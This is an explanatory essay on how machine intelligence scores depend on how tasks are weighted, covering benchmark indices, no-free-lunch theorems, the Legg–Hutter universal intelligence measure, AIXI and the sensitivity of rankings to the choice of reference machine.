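# Which tasks should define machine intelligence: weighting by simplicity or by what matters to humans

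## Why a score for intelligence depends on how tasks are weighted

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do well at tasks that call for reasoning, learning or judgment. To measure it, researchers test a system on many tasks and combine the results into one score. People use these scores to rank commercial AI models, track progress from year to year, and argue about whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means a system can do roughly the range of things humans can. Each score depends on how much weight each task gets. One tradition sets these weights mathematically, giving simple tasks more weight than complicated ones, so that no species or culture sets the standard. Another bases them on what humans can do, earn money from, value or fear.

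### The scoring formula

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as a sum over all the tasks in a collection. In plain notation:

score(A) = Σ weight(t) × performance(A, t)

Here A is the system, t runs over the tasks, and the weights add up to 1. A task is a situation plus a standard of success. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines it as an environment that the system interacts with, paired with a function that grades the whole episode. Performance is the system's expected grade on a task, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A set of tasks together with their weights is called a task distribution, because the weights behave like probabilities. The score is the average grade the system would get if someone repeatedly picked tasks at random, each with probability equal to its weight.

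Suppose there are three tasks and two systems.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score, weights 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the first set of weights, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.74 and beats B easily. If the weights are reversed, B wins by a wider margin, 0.72 to 0.26, though neither system has changed. If task 2 keeps its weight of 0.2, B overtakes A when task 1's weight drops below about 0.48. If A were better at all three tasks, it would lead under any weights, so the choice of weights matters most for systems that are very strong in some areas and very weak in others, as current AI systems tend to be.

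Evaluators can also weight tasks implicitly. Hernández-Orallo points out that if one task gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 10,000, the second will dominate the sum. That may be fine when both rewards are in euros, but otherwise the weights depend on the choice of scale. Weighting also happens within a task such as "navigate a maze", which covers many mazes. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes a task from the distribution its instances are drawn from. If an evaluator samples mostly small mazes, performance on those mazes counts heavily towards the score.

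Published rankings often use explicit weights, and their publishers revise them. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, listed ten weights for version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, including 20% for a test of professional knowledge work and 12% for an exam called Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 groups nine tests into four categories worth 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Both are reasonable ways to build an index, but the 25% weight for coding is a choice by the company, not a finding about intelligence.

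A subtler case is the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human professional, that an AI completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon relative to a task distribution, which METR's 228 tasks represent. Those tasks fall into 79 families of related problems. A family of 20 tasks carries about 9% of the weight if every task counts equally, but about 1.3% if every family does. METR's researchers compromise with a weighting based on the square root of family size, and Nguyen and Fithian follow them. That seems sensible, though a different compromise would have estimated the horizon for a slightly different population of tasks.

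Adding more tasks does not remove the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, notes that tasks in the same benchmark tend to share data sources and design choices, and that different subsets of them produce different winners. Including fifty near-copies of a task in effect gives that task fifty times the weight.

### Average, minimum and threshold

A score depends on both the weights and the aggregation rule, which combines the grades once the weights are set. Arguments about AGI often fail to separate the two. An average lets strength on one task make up for weakness on another. A minimum counts only the worst grade, which in the example is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so B wins whatever the weights are. A threshold rule sets a pass mark and adds up the weights of the tasks a system passes. With a pass mark of 0.5 and the first set of weights, A passes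 tasks worth 90% of the total weight and B passes tasks worth 30%.

Scoring a system by its lowest grade on any task removes the need for weights, but the score still depends on which tasks are on the list. It is far more sensitive to that choice than an average is, since adding one task chosen to make the system fail can set the whole score. Majumdar also proves that the minimum equals the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce, which is reached by putting all the weight on the worst task. A worst-case score is still useful because, as Hernández-Orallo observes, it is harder to inflate by collecting points on many easy problems.

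*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much an overall score depends on the rule for combining ability scores, even when the abilities are weighted equally. It takes ten scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had assigned to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and combines them in several ways. The ordinary average was 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%. The harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, was 0%. A single zero, for storing long-term memories, caused the drop.

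The 16% deserves some suspicion because it depends on how Fourati handled a zero score. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and Fourati got a positive result by replacing the zero with one millionth. Using a number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8%. Fourati's underlying argument, which does not depend on that figure, is that a general system cannot entirely lack an essential faculty, however good its other scores, because weak memory or perception limits everything built on it. This is an argument against letting strengths compensate for weaknesses, but it does not settle how much memory should count in an average.

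### Counting every possible task equally

The obvious neutral policy, giving every possible task the same weight, fails for infinite collections because the weights cannot add up to 1, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. If the shared weight is positive, however tiny, the total is infinite, and if it is zero, the total is zero.

Averaging over the first n tasks on a list and letting n grow does not help either, because the score depends on the order of the list. A system that passes every other task scores one half, but reordering the same tasks so that two passes come before each failure raises its score to two thirds. Any proper weighting of an endless list of tasks must favor some over others, and some finite group of tasks will always hold at least 99% of the weight.

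Equal weights are possible when the collection of tasks is finite, but they can give every method the same score. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a small example. A forecaster predicts the weather on three successive days, learning each day's outcome before predicting the next. With two kinds of weather, there are eight possible histories. A forecasting method is a rule for what to predict after each of the seven possible records so far, so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. For any method, each pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, occurs in exactly one history. So every method gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. If the histories are weighted equally, predicting that tomorrow will resemble today does as well as predicting the opposite.

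Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the general result for search, where a method tests points one after another looking for a good value. Averaged over all possible functions from points to values, any two methods perform identically. A method that climbs toward higher values finds the maximum no faster than one that descends. The theorem holds under these conditions:

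- There are finitely many points to search and finitely many values a point can have.
- Every possible assignment of values to points counts equally.
- Only tests of new points count, so a method pays nothing for revisiting old ones.
- Performance depends on the values the method finds, and running time is irrelevant.

An intelligence test that weights all possible tasks equally would give the same mark to a careful learner and a random guesser, because nearly all of those tasks are noise, with no pattern to learn. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that equal weighting puts the vast majority of the weight on functions that are random or nearly so. If each function is written as a string of bits, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short descriptions.

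In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that the no-free-lunch result holds exactly when all functions in the set are equally likely and shuffling the points of any function in the set always yields another function in the set. Temperature maps don't meet this condition, because neighboring places have similar temperatures and a shuffled map is no longer a plausible map of anywhere. Igel and Toussaint argue that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet it.

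The No Free Lunch theorems are still relevant, even though they do not recommend a uniform distribution, as Wolpert (2020) agrees in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. They show that a method is not necessarily good just because the world has structure, since for every distribution that favors the method there are others that favor its rivals. To justify the method, one has to specify the structure. Wolpert expresses expected performance as a match between two lists of numbers, one for how the method behaves on each problem and one for each problem's probability. This is the same scoring formula, with probabilities as the weights.

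### Generality relative to a distribution

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against the idea of AGI. They say that because no single method is best at every problem, a definition that covers anything computable is not feasible, and they include Legg and Hutter's simplicity-based definition. But the theorems assume that all functions count equally, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights fall steeply as tasks get more complex, so the theorems do not directly apply to their definition. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy spread across infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. That is true if the energy is spread evenly, but a system could use most of it on the tasks that carry most of the weight.

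One of that paper's coauthors, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had argued the point publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun called human generality an illusion and gave chess as an example of how limited people are. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree around the distribution it learns from, but he considered brains general because they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits humans can handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems. That may be true, but "tiny sliver" counts every function equally, including noise. The human share could be quite different under a weighting that favored problems with some structure. At least part of this dispute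 is therefore about weights, though neither side describes it that way.

Majumdar states this dependence as theorems. In that framework, a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One of the definition's nine requirements is breadth, which means that the system must reach the pass mark on tasks that carry nearly all the weight. The first theorem is almost immediate, because a system that passes one task and fails another has breadth if all the weight is on the first task but not if it is all on the second.

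The second theorem concerns small changes to how tasks are weighted. The proof takes any distribution, scales every weight down slightly, and gives the freed share to a task the system fails. The new distribution is close to the old one, but the system now fails on at least that share of the weight. If the share exceeds the allowance for failure, the system no longer counts as broad. The proof assumes that the system fails at least one task in the set and that whoever changes the distribution can deliberately add weight to that task. Ordinary changes in how a system is used need not shift weight toward its failures.

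The result also requires a shift larger than the allowance, so Majumdar overstates it by describing the shifts as arbitrarily small. If the allowance is 5% and the system fails on none of the weight, a shift of 5% or less cannot remove its breadth. If the system already fails on 4%, a shift of slightly more than 1% is enough to remove it. The sudden loss also comes from the threshold rule. If tasks are graded between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the weight changes the average grade by at most one percentage point.

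Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive lack formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies a distribution over tasks. This is a fair demand for definitions but a weaker reason to dismiss the forecasts people actually make, since someone who predicts that AI will outperform humans at most paid work has roughly specified a set of tasks.

Four ways of weighting tasks dominate the debate. Legg and Hutter weight by simplicity, halving a task's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on the mental abilities that psychologists test in humans. OpenAI's charter uses economic value, defining AGI as a system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For questions of safety, one could also weight each task by the harm that success at it could cause, so that skill at designing a pathogen would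 count for far more than skill at chess.

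## Weighting tasks by simplicity: the Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the AI researchers who proposed weighting tasks by simplicity, started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they observed that most expert definitions describe an individual who succeeds at some goal in an environment that is not fully known. They condensed these views into a working definition of intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

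In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned that phrase into an equation, a special case of the scoring formula in the previous section. The tasks are all those a computer could in principle simulate, with one restriction on rewards, and each task's weight depends only on the length of its shortest description.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formal setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that every system they want to measure understands instructions, and they point out that people train animals the same way. The environment determines what earns a reward, so a full description of an environment includes the task. For example,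 chess with a reward for winning is a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

Legg and Hutter's first example is a game with two coins. In each cycle the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is correct half the time, while zero and two are each correct a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, two becomes the best guess, and an agent that keeps count of the results can discover this and switch to it.

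The agent, π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Neither definition depends on what goes on inside, so a human pressing buttons and a huge table of precomputed answers both qualify as agents. Legg and Hutter accept this because they only care how well the agent does. They leave out efficiency for the same reason. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

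### Adding up rewards over time

An environment can run forever, so the measure needs a rule for adding up rewards. Which of two agents is better can depend on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at around cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads 936 to 900.

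Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards, usually handles this with a discount factor, which shrinks a reward by a fixed proportion for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away is worth about 0.42 now, and planning more than about 20 cycles ahead has little effect. Any fixed factor implies such a horizon, and some task always needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and a discount factor would have given them a different one for each value of the factor.

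They solve this by admitting only environments whose total reward over all time cannot exceed 1. The sum is then finite without any discounting. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward there, so V lies between 0 and 1.

This moves preferences about time into the environments rather than removing them, because each environment has its own reward schedule. One environment might give a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, while another gives nothing until cycle one million. The weights of these two kinds of environment then determine how far the overall score favors quick results over patience.

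Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real world does not cap anyone's rewards by arguing that the universe does not give rewards at all. They say a reward is an interpretation of what has happened, such as the pain a person feels after touching something hot. A more accurate model, they say, would have a separate goal system that observes the world and issues the rewards, but they include that system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

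### Kolmogorov complexity

Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible, but some environments have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them. They therefore admit every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose rewards stay within the cap. This infinite set includes games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. As far as anyone knows, it also includes the physical world, since a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

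Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, so Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because few strings of bits have a description much shorter than themselves.

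Legg and Hutter apply this to environments by numbering all the computable ones and taking the complexity of each environment's number. The result depends somewhat on the reference machine. No program can calculate K in general, so a practical test has to approximate it.

An environment with complexity K, meaning that its shortest description is K bits long, gets a weight of 2 to the power −K. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits gets a weight of 1/32, which is the chance of producing a particular 5-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Legg and Hutter favor short descriptions because they want agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to do better on average.

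### The formula and what the weights do

Putting the pieces together gives the measure, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon) |
| Σ | Add up over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest description of environment μ |
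| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of environment μ |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |

The weights add up to at most 1. Any shortfall depends on the reference machine, and rescaling the weights to total 1 would not change the ranking of agents. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as the prototype of a family of measures in which any non-negative numbers can serve as weights. So someone could accept the framework of agents, environments and rewards but replace the simplicity weighting with another.

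The weights fall very quickly:

| Shortest description | Weight | Number of such environments that together weigh as much as one 5-bit environment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | about 0.03 | 1 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 32 |
| 100 bits | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 4 × 10²⁸ |

Suppose one agent collects all the reward in a single 5-bit environment and none anywhere else. Another collects all the reward in one 10-bit environment and one 100-bit environment. The first agent scores about 0.031 and the second about 0.00098. The 100-bit environment changes the second agent's score only in the thirty-first decimal place.

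*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure because an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex. Each environment above 100 bits does have negligible weight, but together they may matter more than the paper suggests. The number of environments can nearly double with each extra bit, which offsets most of the halving in weight. Because the weights have a finite total, the remaining environments together hardly matter beyond some complexity, but this threshold varies with the reference machine and need not be 100 bits.

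### Ranking agents, from random choice to AIXI

Legg and Hutter cannot calculate Υ exactly for any interesting agent, so they rank a few by argument. They place an agent that chooses its actions at random lowest, apart from agents that are trying to fail. It still gets some reward, because some environments give high reward whatever the agent does, but it misses every pattern, however obvious.

A very basic learner does better. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. When it sees a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record of reward 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some regularity this agent can use.

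Legg and Hutter rank the table learner above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose an environment has two buttons and gives a reward only for pressing the left one. The table learner will soon learn to press left about 95% of the time, but Deep Blue will not, because it can only play chess. There are many environments like this, and they carry large weights because their descriptions are very short. Deep Blue's skill at chess can add at most the weight of chess to its score.

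The Legg–Hutter measure gives chess a tiny weight. The BBC's *Coder creates smallest chess game for computers* reports that BootChess is thought to be the smallest chess program. It takes up 487 bytes, or 3,896 bits, and leaves out castling. If that were the shortest description of a chess environment on the reference machine, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻¹¹⁷³. A much shorter description might exist, but even one of 1,000 bits would give chess a weight of only about 10⁻³⁰¹. A small advantage in one very simple environment therefore adds more to an agent's score than perfect chess does.

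The argument assumes that Deep Blue earns little reward outside chess. Its score depends on how its chess moves are translated into actions in other games, and a lucky translation could earn it rewards in a few short environments. That seems a minor problem, because the comparison still shows that the measure gives a narrow specialist little credit, however good it is at its specialty.

Legg and Hutter then improve the table learner in two steps. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner cannot exploit this because it does not connect successive actions, but a version that remembers the last two cycles can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and earn a larger one on the way down. Always climbing yields more than five times as much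 reward as always resting, yet an agent that looks only one reward ahead will rest, while a version that looks two rewards ahead will climb.

Legg and Hutter conclude that each improvement raises universal intelligence. This is plausible, but they do not prove it, and their own examples suggest that it may not always hold. In their alternating game, the reward halves every cycle, so only about a thousandth of the total is left after ten cycles. A learner that takes ten cycles to spot the pattern gains almost nothing from it. A longer memory also needs a bigger table, which takes longer to fill, so it could lower an agent's score in environments that give most of their reward early. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which has the higher score.

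At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier. AIXI works as follows:

- It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with more complex ones less likely according to the same weights, 2^(−K).
- After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.
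- It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explain why no agent can beat AIXI. The sum of an agent's weighted performance over all environments equals its performance in one mixed environment, where the true environment is drawn at random according to the weights and the agent isn't told which one it is. AIXI is by definition the agent that does best in this mixture. Its first place is not evidence that the measure is good, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI.

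*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent with the best average performance across tasks may not be the best at every task. AIXI would have to learn chess from its rewards, so Deep Blue would presumably win the early games. The paper adds that, because AIXI is a method of learning, a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data.

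Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this fails for some choices of the initial probabilities. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) attributes the failure to too little exploration. AIXI tries something new only when it expects to gain from it, so a sufficiently bad initial belief can keep it from taking the action that would prove the belief wrong. AIXI still gets the highest score if its initial probabilities match the weights in the score.

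Nobody can build AIXI, since it relies on K, which no program can compute. Even if K were known, considering every possible future would be infeasible. AIXI serves as an upper limit on the scale.

### Complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives complex tasks less weight. This may seem odd, since the psychologist Linda Gottfredson describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity, and examiners often give more marks for harder questions. Legg and Hutter reply that complexity and difficulty are different things. They ask the reader to imagine an environment with complex relationships between actions and observations that always gives the full reward, whatever the agent does. The environment is complex because its description is long, but the task is very easy because doing nothing is an optimal strategy. They call a problem difficult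 when even its simplest good solution is complex.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity so that preferring simple hypotheses helps an agent on average. The agent does not know which environment it is in and must form hypotheses from what it has seen so far, using Occam's razor to choose among them. These hypotheses describe the whole environment, including parts that have no bearing on reward, so simple environments must carry more weight whether or not they are easy to do well in.

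An environment that always gives the maximum reward does not affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score. Environments that are too hard for any real machine are more troubling. For example, a short program can multiply two enormous prime numbers and reward the agent for recovering them. By Legg and Hutter's standard this is an easy problem, because trying every number in turn is a simple solution, though a real computer might need longer than the age of the universe to carry it out. When an environment has a short description, a short program can usually find good actions by brute-force search. The measure ignores running time, so some of the environments with the largest weights may be too hard for any machine that could be built.

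*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the measure gives very high weight to the simplest problems and uses a universal distribution where one might expect a measure of difficulty. The objection is strongest for comparisons between advanced systems. They will probably all do well in the simplest environments, so they will differ mostly in environments that count for much less. The steep weights are less of a problem for comparing a wide range of agents, from trivial programs to AIXI.

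### Where humans come on the scale

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". The result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which kinds of problem its designers include and how they combine the scores, and Legg and Hutter think culture and values influence both choices. Their own measure, Υ, includes every computable environment and weights each one only by the length of its description. They regard computation as a neutral foundation because all the proposed general models of it have turned out to be equally powerful, which would be surprising if computation were the product of one culture. Υ also doesn't need a comparison group, whereas an IQ score places a person relative to other people.

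Legg and Hutter qualify this claim themselves, noting that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. The idea behind the measure, success at achieving goals, came from experts' definitions of human intelligence. Still, the weights don't depend on any human ability or interest, and the claim seems fair if that is what it means.

Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, where they can spot the structure and exploit it. They are unsure how high people would score in more complex environments compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specializes in processing signals from human senses. They leave the question open for experiments. People might not score very high, because tasks like recognizing a friend's face or following a conversation would take a very long program to describe from scratch. Each such task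 therefore has a negligible weight, however much it matters in a human life.

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, gives the measure a more modest role. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of it is "not literal". They take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI at the far end, but they define points on that continuum by comparison with humans. They define AGI as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest.

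They also acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for AI that is useful in this one. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of tasks too broad could limit it to those of current and future human interest, by excluding the other tasks or giving them less weight. Excluding the other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

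## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

Legg and Hutter's measure weights each task by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A universal computer can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. There are infinitely many universal computers, and a task with a short program on one may need a long program on another. Legg and Hutter knew this but expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines. A well-known theorem limits how much the length of a task's shortest program can differ between any two universal computers, but this limit does almost nothing to keep the ranking of agents from changing.

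### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are universal computers. Because V is universal, some program makes it imitate U. Call this program a translator, and say it is c bits long. Anyone who wants to produce an object on V can put the translator in front of the shortest program for U, so the object's complexity on V is at most c bits more than on U. A second translator gives the same result in the other direction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the theorem with a single constant that covers both directions:

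K_U(x) − c ≤ K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c, for every object x

The constant c is the same for every object. If it is 100 bits, the two machines may give very different values for an object with a complexity of 20 bits, but they will give nearly the same value for one with a complexity of a million bits.

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on prediction. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, giving each computable hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's length in bits on the reference machine. At each step, the forecaster's shortfall is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the shortfalls for a sequence that follows a fixed rule add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the true hypothesis's weight, which is about 0.69 × K. A machine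 that makes the true hypothesis 100 bits longer therefore raises this limit by about 69. That could matter a lot early on, but the limit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the forecasts become accurate with either machine.

In a score for agents, however, the constant appears in an exponent. A difference of c bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by up to 2^c, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. The ranking can change because a new reference machine can raise the weight of one environment while lowering another's. It would stay the same if every weight changed by the same factor.

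The theorem guarantees very little about the ranking. Moving to the new machine can divide agent A's score by at most 2^c and multiply agent B's by at most 2^c, so A is certain to stay ahead only if its score was more than 2^(2c) times B's. For c = 10, that is more than a million times. Gaps that large are hard to find, because some very simple environments give every agent the full reward. If the shortest of these has a 20-bit description, even the worst agent scores at least 2^(−20), or about a millionth. No agent can score more than 1, so with 10-bit translators the theorem does not guarantee the order of any two agents.

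### A machine built around one environment

It is easy to build a machine that favors a particular environment. Take any universal computer as the old machine and choose an environment e. The new machine works as follows:

- Given the one-bit program "1", it runs e.
- Given ten zeros followed by a program p, it runs p exactly as the old machine would.
- Given anything else, it produces nothing.

The new machine is universal because it imitates the old one after reading ten zeros. Environment e now has a one-bit description and a weight of 0.5. The shortest program for every other environment is ten bits longer than before, which divides its weight by 1,024. The old weights added up to at most 1, so all the other environments together now weigh at most about 0.001. An agent's score is half its performance in e, plus at most about 0.001 for its performance in all the others. If two agents'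 performances in e differ by more than 0.002, the one that does better in e ranks higher, regardless of how they perform elsewhere.

Let e be chess, and suppose its shortest description on the old machine is 3,896 bits, the size of the BootChess program. We can compare Deep Blue, which always wins at chess and earns no reward elsewhere, with a table learner that earns no reward at chess but 0.9 in a two-button game with a 5-bit description. We ignore all other environments.

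| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the button game | 0.031 | 0.00003 |
| Weight of chess | about 10⁻¹¹⁷³ | 0.5 |
| Table learner's score | 0.028 | 0.00003 |
| Deep Blue's score | about 10⁻¹¹⁷³ | 0.5 |

Legg and Hutter ranked the table learner above Deep Blue, and the new reference machine reverses that order. The invariance theorem still holds, but the translator that lets the old machine simulate the new one has to include the chess program, so its length, c, is at least several thousand bits.

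Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved more generally that for any computable environment and any margin, however small, some machine gives every agent a score between half its performance in that environment and that half plus the margin. More zeros make the margin smaller, and twenty reduce it to about one millionth. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs some constraint on the machine to avoid bias toward particular environments.

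Changing the reference machine can displace even AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. Hibbard uses a table of AIXI's possible behavior over its first n steps to construct an environment that gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives a chosen rival the full reward in each. If most of the reward comes early, the rival can score higher than AIXI under a reference machine built around this environment. AIXI's initial probabilities still come from the old machine in this comparison.

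### "Entirely subjective"

Leike and Hutter took this much further in 2015 and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their argument builds on a lemma showing that a weighting remains universal if all the weights from one reference machine are scaled down and the freed share is given to any single computable environment.

The simplest of their results concerns AIXI. Suppose AIXI, using the old machine, first presses the left button. A new machine can then assign 99% of the weight to a trap, an environment that gives no reward forever if the first action is "left" and full reward forever otherwise. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with another button scores at least 0.99. The same construction works for any margin.

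Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes within any chosen margin of the top score under some weighting. The proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves exactly like the old mixture of all environments while the agent follows a favored policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose this environment gets 50 times as much weight as the old mixture. An agent that follows the policy can't tell the two apart, so its observations never change those odds. Departing from the policy can earn reward only if the agent is really in the old mixture, which has a probability of 1 in 51, so the expected reward for departing is below 0.02. An agent that maximizes expected reward will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.02 from doing so.

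AIXI is such an agent, and it gets the highest possible score under its own weights. If it follows the favored policy almost exactly, that policy must score almost as high. Leike and Hutter set the threshold low enough that AIXI follows the policy for as long as the remaining rewards matter. But if the favored policy does terribly under the original weights, an AIXI that starts with the dogmatic prior will still follow it and score close to the minimum on the original measure.

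There is even a reference machine on which every agent gets the same score, provided that only the first m steps count. Each of its programs begins with an m-bit key that determines, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two possible actions. All keys have equal weight, so each action is as likely to be swapped as not, and the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

Leike and Hutter show that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so this test cannot replace weights as a way to rank agents. For any two policies that differ, some environment leads up to the point where they first choose differently, then gives full reward forever for one policy's choice and none for the other's. Combined with Hibbard's construction, this means that if two agents' performance differs in any environment, one reference machine will rank the first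 higher and another will rank the second higher.

Calling the measure "entirely subjective" is fair if it means that the mathematics does not determine the ranking, but goes too far if it suggests that all reference machines are equally reasonable. The proofs show that bad machines exist by using machines designed to produce the result, which Leike and Hutter say should be considered unnatural. The measure could still be useful if someone could say what makes a machine natural.

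### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favor environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would favor environments built from logical rules. An engineer trying to raise an agent's score would therefore work on different skills depending on the reference machine.

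Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's size by restricting its state–symbol complexity. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a table with one rule for each combination of internal state and tape symbol, so a machine with 7 states and 4 symbols has 28 rules. Each rule specifies one of 4 symbols to write, one of 2 directions to move and one of 7 states to enter next. That makes 56 options, or about 5.8 bits per rule. The whole table holds about 163 bits, far too few to store a 3,896-bit chess program.

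A size limit on the reference machine rules out machines that arbitrarily favor a complicated environment, but it may not rule out those that favor simple traps like the one that defeats AIXI. Which machines count as small also depends on describing computers as Turing machines, and another model of computation would give a different list. Nobody has proved that all machines below some size limit would rank interesting agents the same way, but Leike and Hutter's theorems do not disprove it.

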